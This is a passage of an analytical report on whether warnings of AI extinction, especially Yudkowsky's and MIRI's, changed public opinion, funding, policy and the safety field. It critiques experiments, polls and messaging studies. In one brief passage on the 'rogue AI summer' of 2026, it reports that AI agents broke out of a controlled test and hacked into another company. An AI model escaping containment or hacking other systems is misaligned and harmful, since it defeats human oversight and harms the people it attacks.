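### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

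They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about extinction and similar catastrophes, another's were about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

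Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines slightly raised concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, they increased ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. These increases equal between 3 and 7 percent of each scale's range.

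If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. This is what happened to them.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
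| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The seventh, a 0.42-point fall in the second study, just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The fall didn't recur in the third study, where the true change probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, judging by the reported p-values. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt a large distraction effect on people's opinions, but they can't rule out a small one on how serious people think present harms would be.

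Participants in all groups of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That wording is more careful than "do not distract" in the paper's title, and fits the mixed results better.

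The design also limits what the experiments can show about 2023. By February 2024 the control group had lived through a year of real headlines, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more. The control group read nothing, so some of the changes could come from reading about AI at all. A rating scale also lets people say they are very worried about every risk. The critics' complaint was about scarce attention, so a better test would make participants choose between concerns, for example by dividing a fixed sum between charities. Hoes and Gilardi came closer in the first two studies, where they asked people to rank the risks, but they don't discuss those results in the paper.

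### Searches, grants and legislators' time

Besides changing opinions, extinction talk could draw Google searches, donations and policy away from present harms. In late 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the extinction camp, looked for signs of this.

The search analysis covered 14 topics related to present harms, including the names of prominent critics and their organizations. It estimated how interest in each topic changed with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose along with interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1.

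This method works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and a lawsuit or a new product could easily have done so. The forum member admitted that the evidence was weak. Still, the results are evidence against a general collapse of interest. The critics may even have gained from the warnings, because reporters looking for a second opinion on extinction had a reason to call them.

Funders also kept supporting work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may have been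 planned before the warnings. ChatGPT also made every kind of AI work more fashionable, so funding for work on present harms could have grown less than it would have if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The same problem affects any count of news stories. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month about AI's dangers, 5 on extinction and 95 on present harms, and a year later runs 150, 20 on extinction and 130 on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 95 to 87 percent, even though the number has risen. Whether extinction displaced anything depends on what the editor would have printed in place of the 15 extra extinction stories. Only a study of editors' decisions could establish that, and neither the surveys nor the content analyses covered them.

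Governments have the tightest limits on their attention, because a minister or a committee can deal with only so much in a year. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, so concern about extinction hadn't pushed these off the American agenda. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the critics' fears better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers had said beforehand that existing international bodies and national governments could best handle present harms. That is a sensible reason to give one summit a narrow subject, but it helps people suffering those harms only if the other bodies address them.

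According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The essay itself questions whether rich countries should decide which AI risk matters most, since poorer countries may suffer more from misinformation of the kind already seen in Kenya. News outlets in Africa seem to have had similar priorities. In the sample Allaham and colleagues studied, African outlets gave more coverage to societal risks, and less to existential risks, than outlets in any other region.

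## Did the exposure change what the public believes?

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, asked 350 Americans to read or watch one of seven news items about AI. One item was Yudkowsky's TIME article, published weeks earlier, in which he forecast that everyone would die and demanded a worldwide halt. Participants answered the same questions before and after.

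### Seven news items, 50 people each

The Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and surveyed a separate group of 50 people for each item. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, starting with the most likely. They also estimated the chance that AI would cause it and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted a person's awareness as raised if, after reading, they added AI to their list or moved it up.

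| Item | Awareness rose in | Change in mean estimated chance of extinction | Change in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| TIME, by Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| TIME, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about +4 points | +1.3 |
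| Fox News article on Hinton | about 30% | about +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House | about 30% | about +8 points | +0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction more than any other item. It raised awareness and concern about as much as the interviews with Russell and Marcus, who made much milder claims.

With so few readers, the order of the items means little. His 48 percent is 24 people, two fewer than The Economist's 52 percent. The margin of error on a result like his is about 14 points either way, so even the gap between him and Fox News could be chance. A few readers can also shift an average of 50 estimates. Two who jumped from 5 percent to 95 would add 3.6 points to the mean, which is more than his lead over CNN.

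The Existential Risk Observatory also asked whether laboratories should observe the six-month pause that the pause letter requested. Across the items, the share who said yes rose from 24 to 39 percent, and support for a government ban if the laboratories didn't act rose from 22 to 35 percent. Fox News was the exception, with fewer people saying yes afterwards. Support for the laboratory pause was highest, at 54 percent, among people who had watched Russell or Marcus, who were both arguing for it. Yudkowsky had told his readers that the pause was too short, but they became more willing to vote in an imagined referendum on a pause, by 1.5 points out of 10. Only Russell's viewers matched that rise.

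The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. People who have just read that AI will kill everyone can easily guess what a survey is about when it asks them what might cause human extinction. Some people would also change their lists if they answered twice without reading anything in between, and the scoring counted moves up without subtracting moves down. A control group that read about something else would have shown how much of the 48 percent came from the article.

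The Existential Risk Observatory took its second measurement straight after the reading, so it couldn't tell how long the effect lasted. The same was true of its first study, which tested ten earlier items on 500 American and Dutch participants in December 2022. The summary of that study cites previous research in which about half of such effects persisted. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent in the first study, so items by other people were already moving readers in the same direction before Yudkowsky gave any of his 2023 interviews.

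The Observatory didn't weight its results to correct for the ways Prolific's users differ from typical Americans. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. When asked about its sample size, the Observatory said that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is right for the overall rise after reading, but not for comparisons between articles.

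Two errors in the write-up suggest that nobody checked it closely. It reports an increase in awareness from 6.9 to 12.3 percent as 178 percent growth, but the correct figure is 78 percent. The number of participants is 350 in one post and 300 in the other, although both describe seven items with 50 people each.

The Observatory also wanted to find that such articles work. Its director, Barten, co-wrote the other TIME article, so it is somewhat reassuring that the article did poorly. Advocates with an interest in the result are a recurring problem in this research. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book that Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. That study had no control group either, and its participants had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

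These experiments make it very likely that reading an article about extinction makes people think and worry about it for at least a few minutes. Hoes and Gilardi, who did use a control group, also found that extinction headlines raised that concern, though only slightly. But most Americans never read Yudkowsky's article, so even a large effect on its readers could have changed national opinion very little.

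### Naming AI without a hint

The Observatory has since repeated its opening question without giving participants anything to read first. It counts people as aware of the risk if they include AI, "robots" or "computers" among their three likely causes of human extinction, but "technology" doesn't count. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results so far, which are the best record of unprompted awareness. The margins of error below assume 300 participants per survey, the number the Observatory gives.

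| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

For a share *p* of *n* people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). In April 2023 *p* was 0.12, so the margin was 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300), or 3.7 points. In 2026 *p* was 0.34, and the same formula gives 5.4 points. Among the kind of people who use Prolific, the true share was therefore probably between 8 and 16 percent in 2023 and between 29 and 39 percent in 2026. These ranges are far apart, so awareness in this group almost certainly rose.

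The smaller changes are less certain. A change between two surveys contains the sampling error of both, so its margin of error is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. From April 2023 to April 2024, measured awareness rose 3 points with a margin of 5.5, so actual awareness could have risen by 8 points or fallen by 2. The 10-point rise between December 2025 and the latest survey has a margin of about 7 points, so it is probably real.

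Five points of the 27-point rise came between December 2022 and April 2023, a period that included the Bankless interview and the TIME article, but also GPT-4's release and the pause letter. Another 3 points came in the following year, when TED released Yudkowsky's talk and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. The remaining 19 points, about 70 percent of the rise, came after April 2024. This timing makes it hard to credit most of the increase to Yudkowsky's 2023 appearances.

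Otto Barten, who published the series, calls its method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously, and others contradict themselves. He doesn't think the latest figure means much by itself, so it is unfortunate that his headline presents it as a fact about "the US public". In a later discussion he defended the open question as a better test than asking people for probabilities. He is probably right that it avoids putting the idea into their heads. But it measures what comes to mind, and a person can name AI as one of three possible causes while thinking all three extremely unlikely.

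The first figure, 7 percent, may include Dutch participants. The December 2022 study recruited both Americans and Dutch people, and its summary doesn't break down their answers to this question by country, though the Observatory's later posts describe the whole series as American. If the figure does include Dutch participants, part of the change between the first and second figures could reflect a difference between countries.

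YouGov asked a similar question with a fixed list of causes. In its August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 percent of Americans chose robots or AI as one of up to three likely causes of extinction. Four months later, 24 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI, even though they had no list to remind them of it. YouGov's list also reminded people of asteroids and solar flares, which may have led some to choose those instead of AI. Still, the comparison suggests that Prolific's users think about AI more than most Americans do.

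In Britain, where the same question has been asked for longer, the share choosing AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 5 percent in 2016 to 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent just after the extinction statement, according to YouGov (2023). AI was the only cause that more people chose than the year before. This is better evidence than the Observatory's that something changed in the first half of 2023, because YouGov weights its samples to resemble the population. But the share of Britons who expected humanity to die out in their lifetime hadn't risen.

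### What national polls found

Most polls on AI are run only once, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable figures are rare. Of the questions pollsters have repeated since 2023, the closest to Yudkowsky's claim is how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It first appeared in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 American adults on 3 April, five days after the TIME article. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned.

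Critics thought the poll had made people more worried, because an earlier question quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". A week later YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. This time it asked about the pause last, let people answer that AI couldn't possibly end humanity, and listed eight other threats alongside AI. The total was again 46 percent. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

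The agreement between the two polls suggests that the order of the questions did not distort the answers, but other results from the second poll show that people readily say they are concerned. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause, which makes no sense if taken literally.

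The concern didn't grow in the following months. YouGov put it at 43 percent that November, and MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen to 36 percent by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37 percent in March and 43 percent in June, still slightly below the first reading.

Other pollsters asked different questions and found a similar lack of growth. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) tracks how many people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks how many think it does more harm than good. In May 2023, Reuters' *61% of Americans think AI threatens humanity's future* (2023) reported an Ipsos poll on whether AI could threaten civilization. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* (2026) reported a later one on whether AI could get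 out of control and put humankind's future at risk.

| View of AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | – |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Could threaten civilization or humankind (Reuters) | 61% | – | about 62% | 62% |

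None of the four measures was more than a point higher in its latest reading than in 2023, though the last row mixes two wordings and the later figures cover only registered voters. Some people who heard about extinction in 2023 found it plausible, but apparently no growing majority has since come to agree with them.

Pew is the only one of the four with figures from before 2023. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and stayed there. So Americans became warier at about the time Yudkowsky was giving his interviews. Pew's question isn't about extinction, though, and people can dislike AI in daily life because of spam or cheating in schools.

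More recently, worry about jobs has grown. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 24 percent in May 2023.

Nearly all these questions are about whether extinction is possible or worrying. They don't measure belief that it is nearly certain, the claim that distinguished Yudkowsky from the other people giving warnings. A Politico poll of September 2026 came closer to measuring that belief. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20 percent saw a significant risk, and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to say destruction was almost certain.

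If those answers are sincere, tens of millions of Americans now hold roughly Yudkowsky's view. There is no earlier figure for comparison, and few people seem to act on such a belief. Three months earlier, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't put AI in their top two, so only about 2 percent expected extinction and also made AI a top issue. Some may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, but many were probably agreeing with a dramatic statement without having thought much about it.

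Other polls from that autumn suggest that people oppose stopping AI even when they fear it. Most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but very few want to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They would rather slow it down, partly because they want the United States to stay ahead of China. In a poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers.

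Wording also strongly affects answers to policy questions. In April 2023, between 57 and 69 percent of Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some AI development, depending on the poll and the phrasing. That month, 24 percent of the Observatory's participants said yes to a pause before they read anything, but the Observatory also offered "maybe" as an answer, and yes and maybe together came to 61 percent. The answer options thus made a bigger difference than any of the seven news items. Wording matters for questions about danger too. In December 2025, 75 percent of Britons told YouGov that they were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity, a far larger share than has ever picked AI from YouGov's list of likely causes of extinction.

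### ChatGPT, other scientists and the summer of 2026

Americans and Britons became warier of AI in 2023, and after 2024 AI came to mind more readily as a cause of extinction. Yudkowsky could have contributed to both changes, but so could several much larger events.

A rough calculation limits how much Yudkowsky can have changed public opinion directly. The United States has about 260 million adults, so a 5-point change in a national poll represents 13 million people. If his TIME article changed the answers of 48 percent of its readers, as in the Observatory's experiment, it would have needed about 27 million American readers to produce that shift, and all of them would have had to remember it until they were polled. Even if each of the Bankless interview's roughly 295,000 YouTube views came from a different American, and half of those viewers started naming AI in their answers, the national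 figure would have risen by only about 0.06 points.

He could have reached far more people indirectly, through reporters and guests on other shows who repeated what he said. Fox News asked the White House about his forecast, and millions of people may have heard the idea that way without learning his name. Nobody has measured this indirect reach, so the estimate above rules out a large direct effect on the public but not a large indirect one.

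ChatGPT reached more people than any of the warnings. At least 80 percent of participants in each of the Observatory's April 2023 surveys had heard of it, and the Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT's release explained the rise in awareness since December. The first survey took place just after the release, so we can't use it to tell what people thought before. The 7 percent already includes part of any immediate effect the release had.

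In YouGov's second poll, 63 percent of people who frequently used AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 37 percent of those who never used it. Using AI may have made the warnings believable, but age may explain much of the difference. Young adults were twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned, and they presumably use AI more.

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, surveyed Americans in 2021 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The institute reported in its summary that people had become significantly more concerned. But Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found a significant change in only nine of 93 comparisons between the two years. If they used the usual 5% threshold without correcting for the number of tests, about five would appear by chance even if nothing had changed. Opinion seems to have changed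 on only a few points.

The influence of other scientists is harder to separate from Yudkowsky's, because they were talking about the same danger in the same months. YouGov linked the British increase to ChatGPT and the extinction statement, whose signers had far more scientific standing than he did. That is plausible, since the poll came out days after the statement. But YouGov had last asked the question in Britain 15 months earlier, so the increase could have happened at any time in between, including the weeks after the TIME article.

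Barten attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger of extinction, and heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. These events reached a larger audience than any podcast could have in 2023. A poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about a slowdown, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing.

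Even so, the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. Over roughly the same period, unprompted awareness in the Observatory's surveys rose by 10 points. The incidents may have converted few sceptics but made people who already thought the danger possible more likely to mention it unprompted. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the surveys used different kinds of samples.

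None of these series separates people who had heard Yudkowsky from people who hadn't. Even if one did, his listeners would differ from everyone else, because people who sit through a three-hour interview about AI were probably already interested or worried. Researchers can avoid this problem only by randomly assigning who hears what. Mitts and Raviv designed such an experiment in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (2024), varying both the message and the person delivering it in a survey representative of the American public. That is the right method, but their themes were racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, and did not include extinction.

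### Jobs and children against extinction

The warnings of 2023 may not have produced a lasting rise in fear, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that a different message would have done better. They reason that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about things unlike their own experience. A message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, may get people's attention and then be dismissed. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, amid news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

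A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

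Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which had the most consistent scores. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups and no higher than fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The sample was large enough to take the ranking seriously. Each person saw each message about three times on average, so each message could be picked about 3,500 times. The responses of Jain's voters, who thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher, support the same conclusion.

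But the method produces only a ranking, so some theme has to come last, even if it works nearly as well as the others. If a message about jobs got 12 percent of people to sign a petition and one about extinction got 10 percent, the extinction message would still rank lower. Participants also said which messages they found compelling, but didn't have to act on them.

Short messages also put extinction at a disadvantage. The researchers kept all 18 to a similar length, which was fair in one sense, but a sentence about AI killing everyone needs an explanation of how and why in a way that a sentence about losing your job does not. Yudkowsky gave that explanation in whole articles and interviews, and the test doesn't show how those would have done. One badly chosen message can also sharply lower the score of a theme that has only three. A message about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker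 doubt what was real pulled the mental health score well down.

The psychological explanation is weaker than the ranking. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, showed mass death and still moved the public, as the researchers acknowledge. They answer that viewers in 1983 remembered real bombed cities. That would explain why people could relate to the film, but not why a reminder of death didn't drive them away. The Observatory's participants also grew more concerned after reading about extinction, although the theory predicts that many would dismiss it. People may simply find extinction by AI less believable than losing their jobs to it.

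The researchers have an interest in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies which parts of the public will respond to messages about AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to mobilize people in favor of regulation, and they recommend the kind of campaign that such organizations run. But they have no obvious reason to play down the risk of extinction. They say that the early warnings moved them to act and that logical analysis supports the view that the danger is real.

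Their advice also assumes that worry about one danger will lead to laws against another. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw AI's effect on their work as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Those who did turn to politicians might ask for unemployment benefits or limits on layoffs, and parents might ask for age checks on chatbots. A government could grant all of this and still allow the training runs that Yudkowsky wanted to stop.

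## How did the exposure change the AI safety field and its reputation?

Yudkowsky had called the Bankless interview an experiment and expected it to do more harm than good, but MIRI judged the results more favorably. Within a year, MIRI had moved its main effort from alignment research to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superhuman AI.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, because they assumed a smarter mind would be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. It then spent some years building communities of people who cared about the problem, and from 2013 concentrated on research. It aimed its outreach mostly at technical people who might do such research.

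In MIRI's January strategy update (2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the latest change. He wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Communication would support that goal, and research would probably come after both. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI would ask them for an "off switch", the laws and technical controls needed to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's top priority.

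Bourgon's two main reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that what he called the moderate success of its communications had made it more hopeful about a political solution. The reception of the Bankless interview and the TIME article had pleasantly surprised MIRI, and the article was TIME's most visited page for a week. He also thought that ChatGPT had made extinction easier to discuss and that Hinton's and Bengio's public statements had been pivotal. Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI in 2023, which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom).

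This is good evidence that the appearances affected MIRI, because its chief executive named them when he explained the decision. But they probably sped up a change that was already coming. Soares had declared the main research effort a failure more than two years before the Bankless interview. Bourgon had also begun leading the institute on a trial basis in February 2023, according to MIRI's announcement of his appointment that October, so part of the reorganization started before anyone could have learned much about the public's response. MIRI's evidence of that response was also weak, since page visits include people who read the article to mock it.

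Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

One of his colleagues, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She supported a short push for regulation but thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity. She thought the debate needed technical arguments for regulators, government science advisers and decision makers at AI companies more than it needed philosophical arguments for the public. She expected to achieve more by influencing the companies than by hoping for major regulation within three years. Later events partly supported her view, since in 2026 the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and the American president refused one. However, the company heads cited incidents and new abilities, which weren't quite the kind of research she had in mind.

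Readers were also divided. Several commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* praised the institute for admitting that its old plan wasn't working. One feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and only dissuade people from technical research. Another said that talking to ordinary people and policymakers would now be their own top priority.

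These two comments are a prediction and a statement of intent, and there is no good count of how many people started or left safety work because of Yudkowsky's public appearances. He had certainly recruited people earlier. The LessWrong member who asked him in 2023 to improve or step aside joined the field because of him, presumably before the podcasts.

### Blunt on purpose

In May 2024 MIRI's communications manager published a plan with the objective "Shut it Down". According to MIRI, its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with national security experience. It wanted to reach the general public because elected politicians try to please voters. It also meant to keep arguing with technical people, who would hold its claims to a high standard.

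The manager had received a lot of advice to be more diplomatic and explained why MIRI was ignoring it. Lawmakers normally build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI feared that this process would make a law to prevent extinction too weak to work. It concluded that legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they truly believed that superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Other organizations were already taking the moderate approach, and the manager said that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private and softened the message in public.

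This reasoning fits a worldwide halt better than it fits the off switch. A halt would require so much sacrifice that few people would support it to avoid a small risk. But a legislator who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent already has a good reason to want the means of stopping AI development, since having them requires much less sacrifice than using them. MIRI could have sought support for that part of its program without persuading anyone that doom was nearly certain.

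MIRI had too little of Yudkowsky's time and energy, and didn't plan to invest in making him more famous. It hoped to find another spokesperson and perhaps invest heavily in them. It planned to leave protests, and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, to other groups.

The manager admitted that it was hard to measure how well articles, podcasts and interviews worked. Growing the communications team was one of MIRI's main aims for 2024, and by December 2025 the team had about seven full-time members, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI still wanted to hire someone to find out which arguments and formats were effective. It had therefore followed its new strategy for almost two years based mostly on impressions, which an organization gets mainly from people who choose to talk to it.

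### The book

The plan had included a short book for general readers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025, with a long online supplement and a draft treaty. Yudkowsky had told insiders in "Death with Dignity" that survival was unattainable. In the book, he and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if it is built with present methods, but they stress that nobody has built it yet and that governments can prevent it. The forecast is about as grim as before, but readers can now ask politicians for preventive action.

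A LessWrong thread, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, reported that the book had reached seventh place on the newspaper's combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth among hardcovers. A commenter found this hard to reconcile with the small number of Amazon reviews. A rank shows that a book outsold most others for a week, but not how many copies it sold. In an appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2025) wrote that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had brought in.

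MIRI cared more about attention. It estimated that interviews with the authors had received millions of views and reported that various members of Congress had said the book had affected their thinking. One of them, Brad Sherman, held it up in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Some of this praise may have been politeness, and MIRI conceded that it remained to be seen how much would turn into action. By June 2026 the book was available in seven other languages, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), which also introduced the institute's new channel for AI news.

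The endorsements came from an unusual mix of people, including Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Arguing that doom was nearly certain had clearly not made prominent people unwilling to be associated with the book's authors. The endorsers didn't necessarily share the book's conclusion, though, and Bengio's own estimate of the risk in 2023 had been much lower.

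Reviewers split sharply, as MIRI acknowledged. The Guardian's David Shariatmadari thought the book clear and urged people to read it, and Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors were earnest but mistaken and had made no scientific case. Steven Levy of Wired felt the scenarios were too bizarre to be true but admitted he couldn't be sure. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer thought the only question that mattered about such a book was whether it was correct.

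Some unfavorable reviews came from people who worry about AI themselves. Gary Marcus, who had spoken in the same TED session as Yudkowsky, wrote that the situation was worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". Clara Collier, in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work and thought it left premises unexplained. A critic quoted her review in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI's request for money on the Effective Altruism Forum.

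That fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, had a target of $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million and a matching grant added $1.6 million, together about 57 percent of the target. MIRI then received large gifts from two more donors, one of them anonymous, which it reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, within the range of the previous six years, but it had changed how it used the money. For 2026 it budgeted $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on policy.

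### "Paid to be doomers"

The backlash began well before the book. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI, published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's website. He called concern about AI risk a moral panic and said it had developed into a cult.

Andreessen borrowed an economist's distinction based on Prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely wanted the alcohol ban for the good of society, while "bootleggers" wanted it for profit. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and that many supposed Baptists in AI were bootleggers too. He wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers".

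Andreessen claimed that the believers were demanding airstrikes on data centers and "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky had proposed the airstrikes in his TIME article, but the nuclear strikes were a misreading that he had publicly corrected two months earlier. Andreessen was using a distorted version of one man's proposal to discredit everyone who worked on AI risk. This is the clearest case of the article damaging other people's reputations.

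In the essay, he also applies "doomer" to people who worry about hate speech, misinformation and lost jobs. This usage puts Timnit Gebru and the other critics of the pause letter in the same group as the people they were criticizing.

Andreessen argues that AI won't cause extinction because it is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and has no history of evolution that would make it want to kill anyone. He thinks it will no more develop its own motives than a toaster will. He is right that nobody should assume an AI has an animal's drives. But Stockfish isn't alive either, and it finds moves that beat its opponent. The case for doom needs a system that chooses effective steps toward a goal, and Andreessen doesn't explain why code couldn't do that.

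His attack on motives proves less than he suggests. The odds that AI is dangerous, after hearing a warning, are

new odds = old odds × P(warning if AI is dangerous) / P(warning if it isn't)

If a paid expert would warn of danger whether or not it was real, the warning neither raises nor lowers the odds of danger. The same holds for reassurance from an investor who would gain from it either way, so the arguments are a better guide than either statement.

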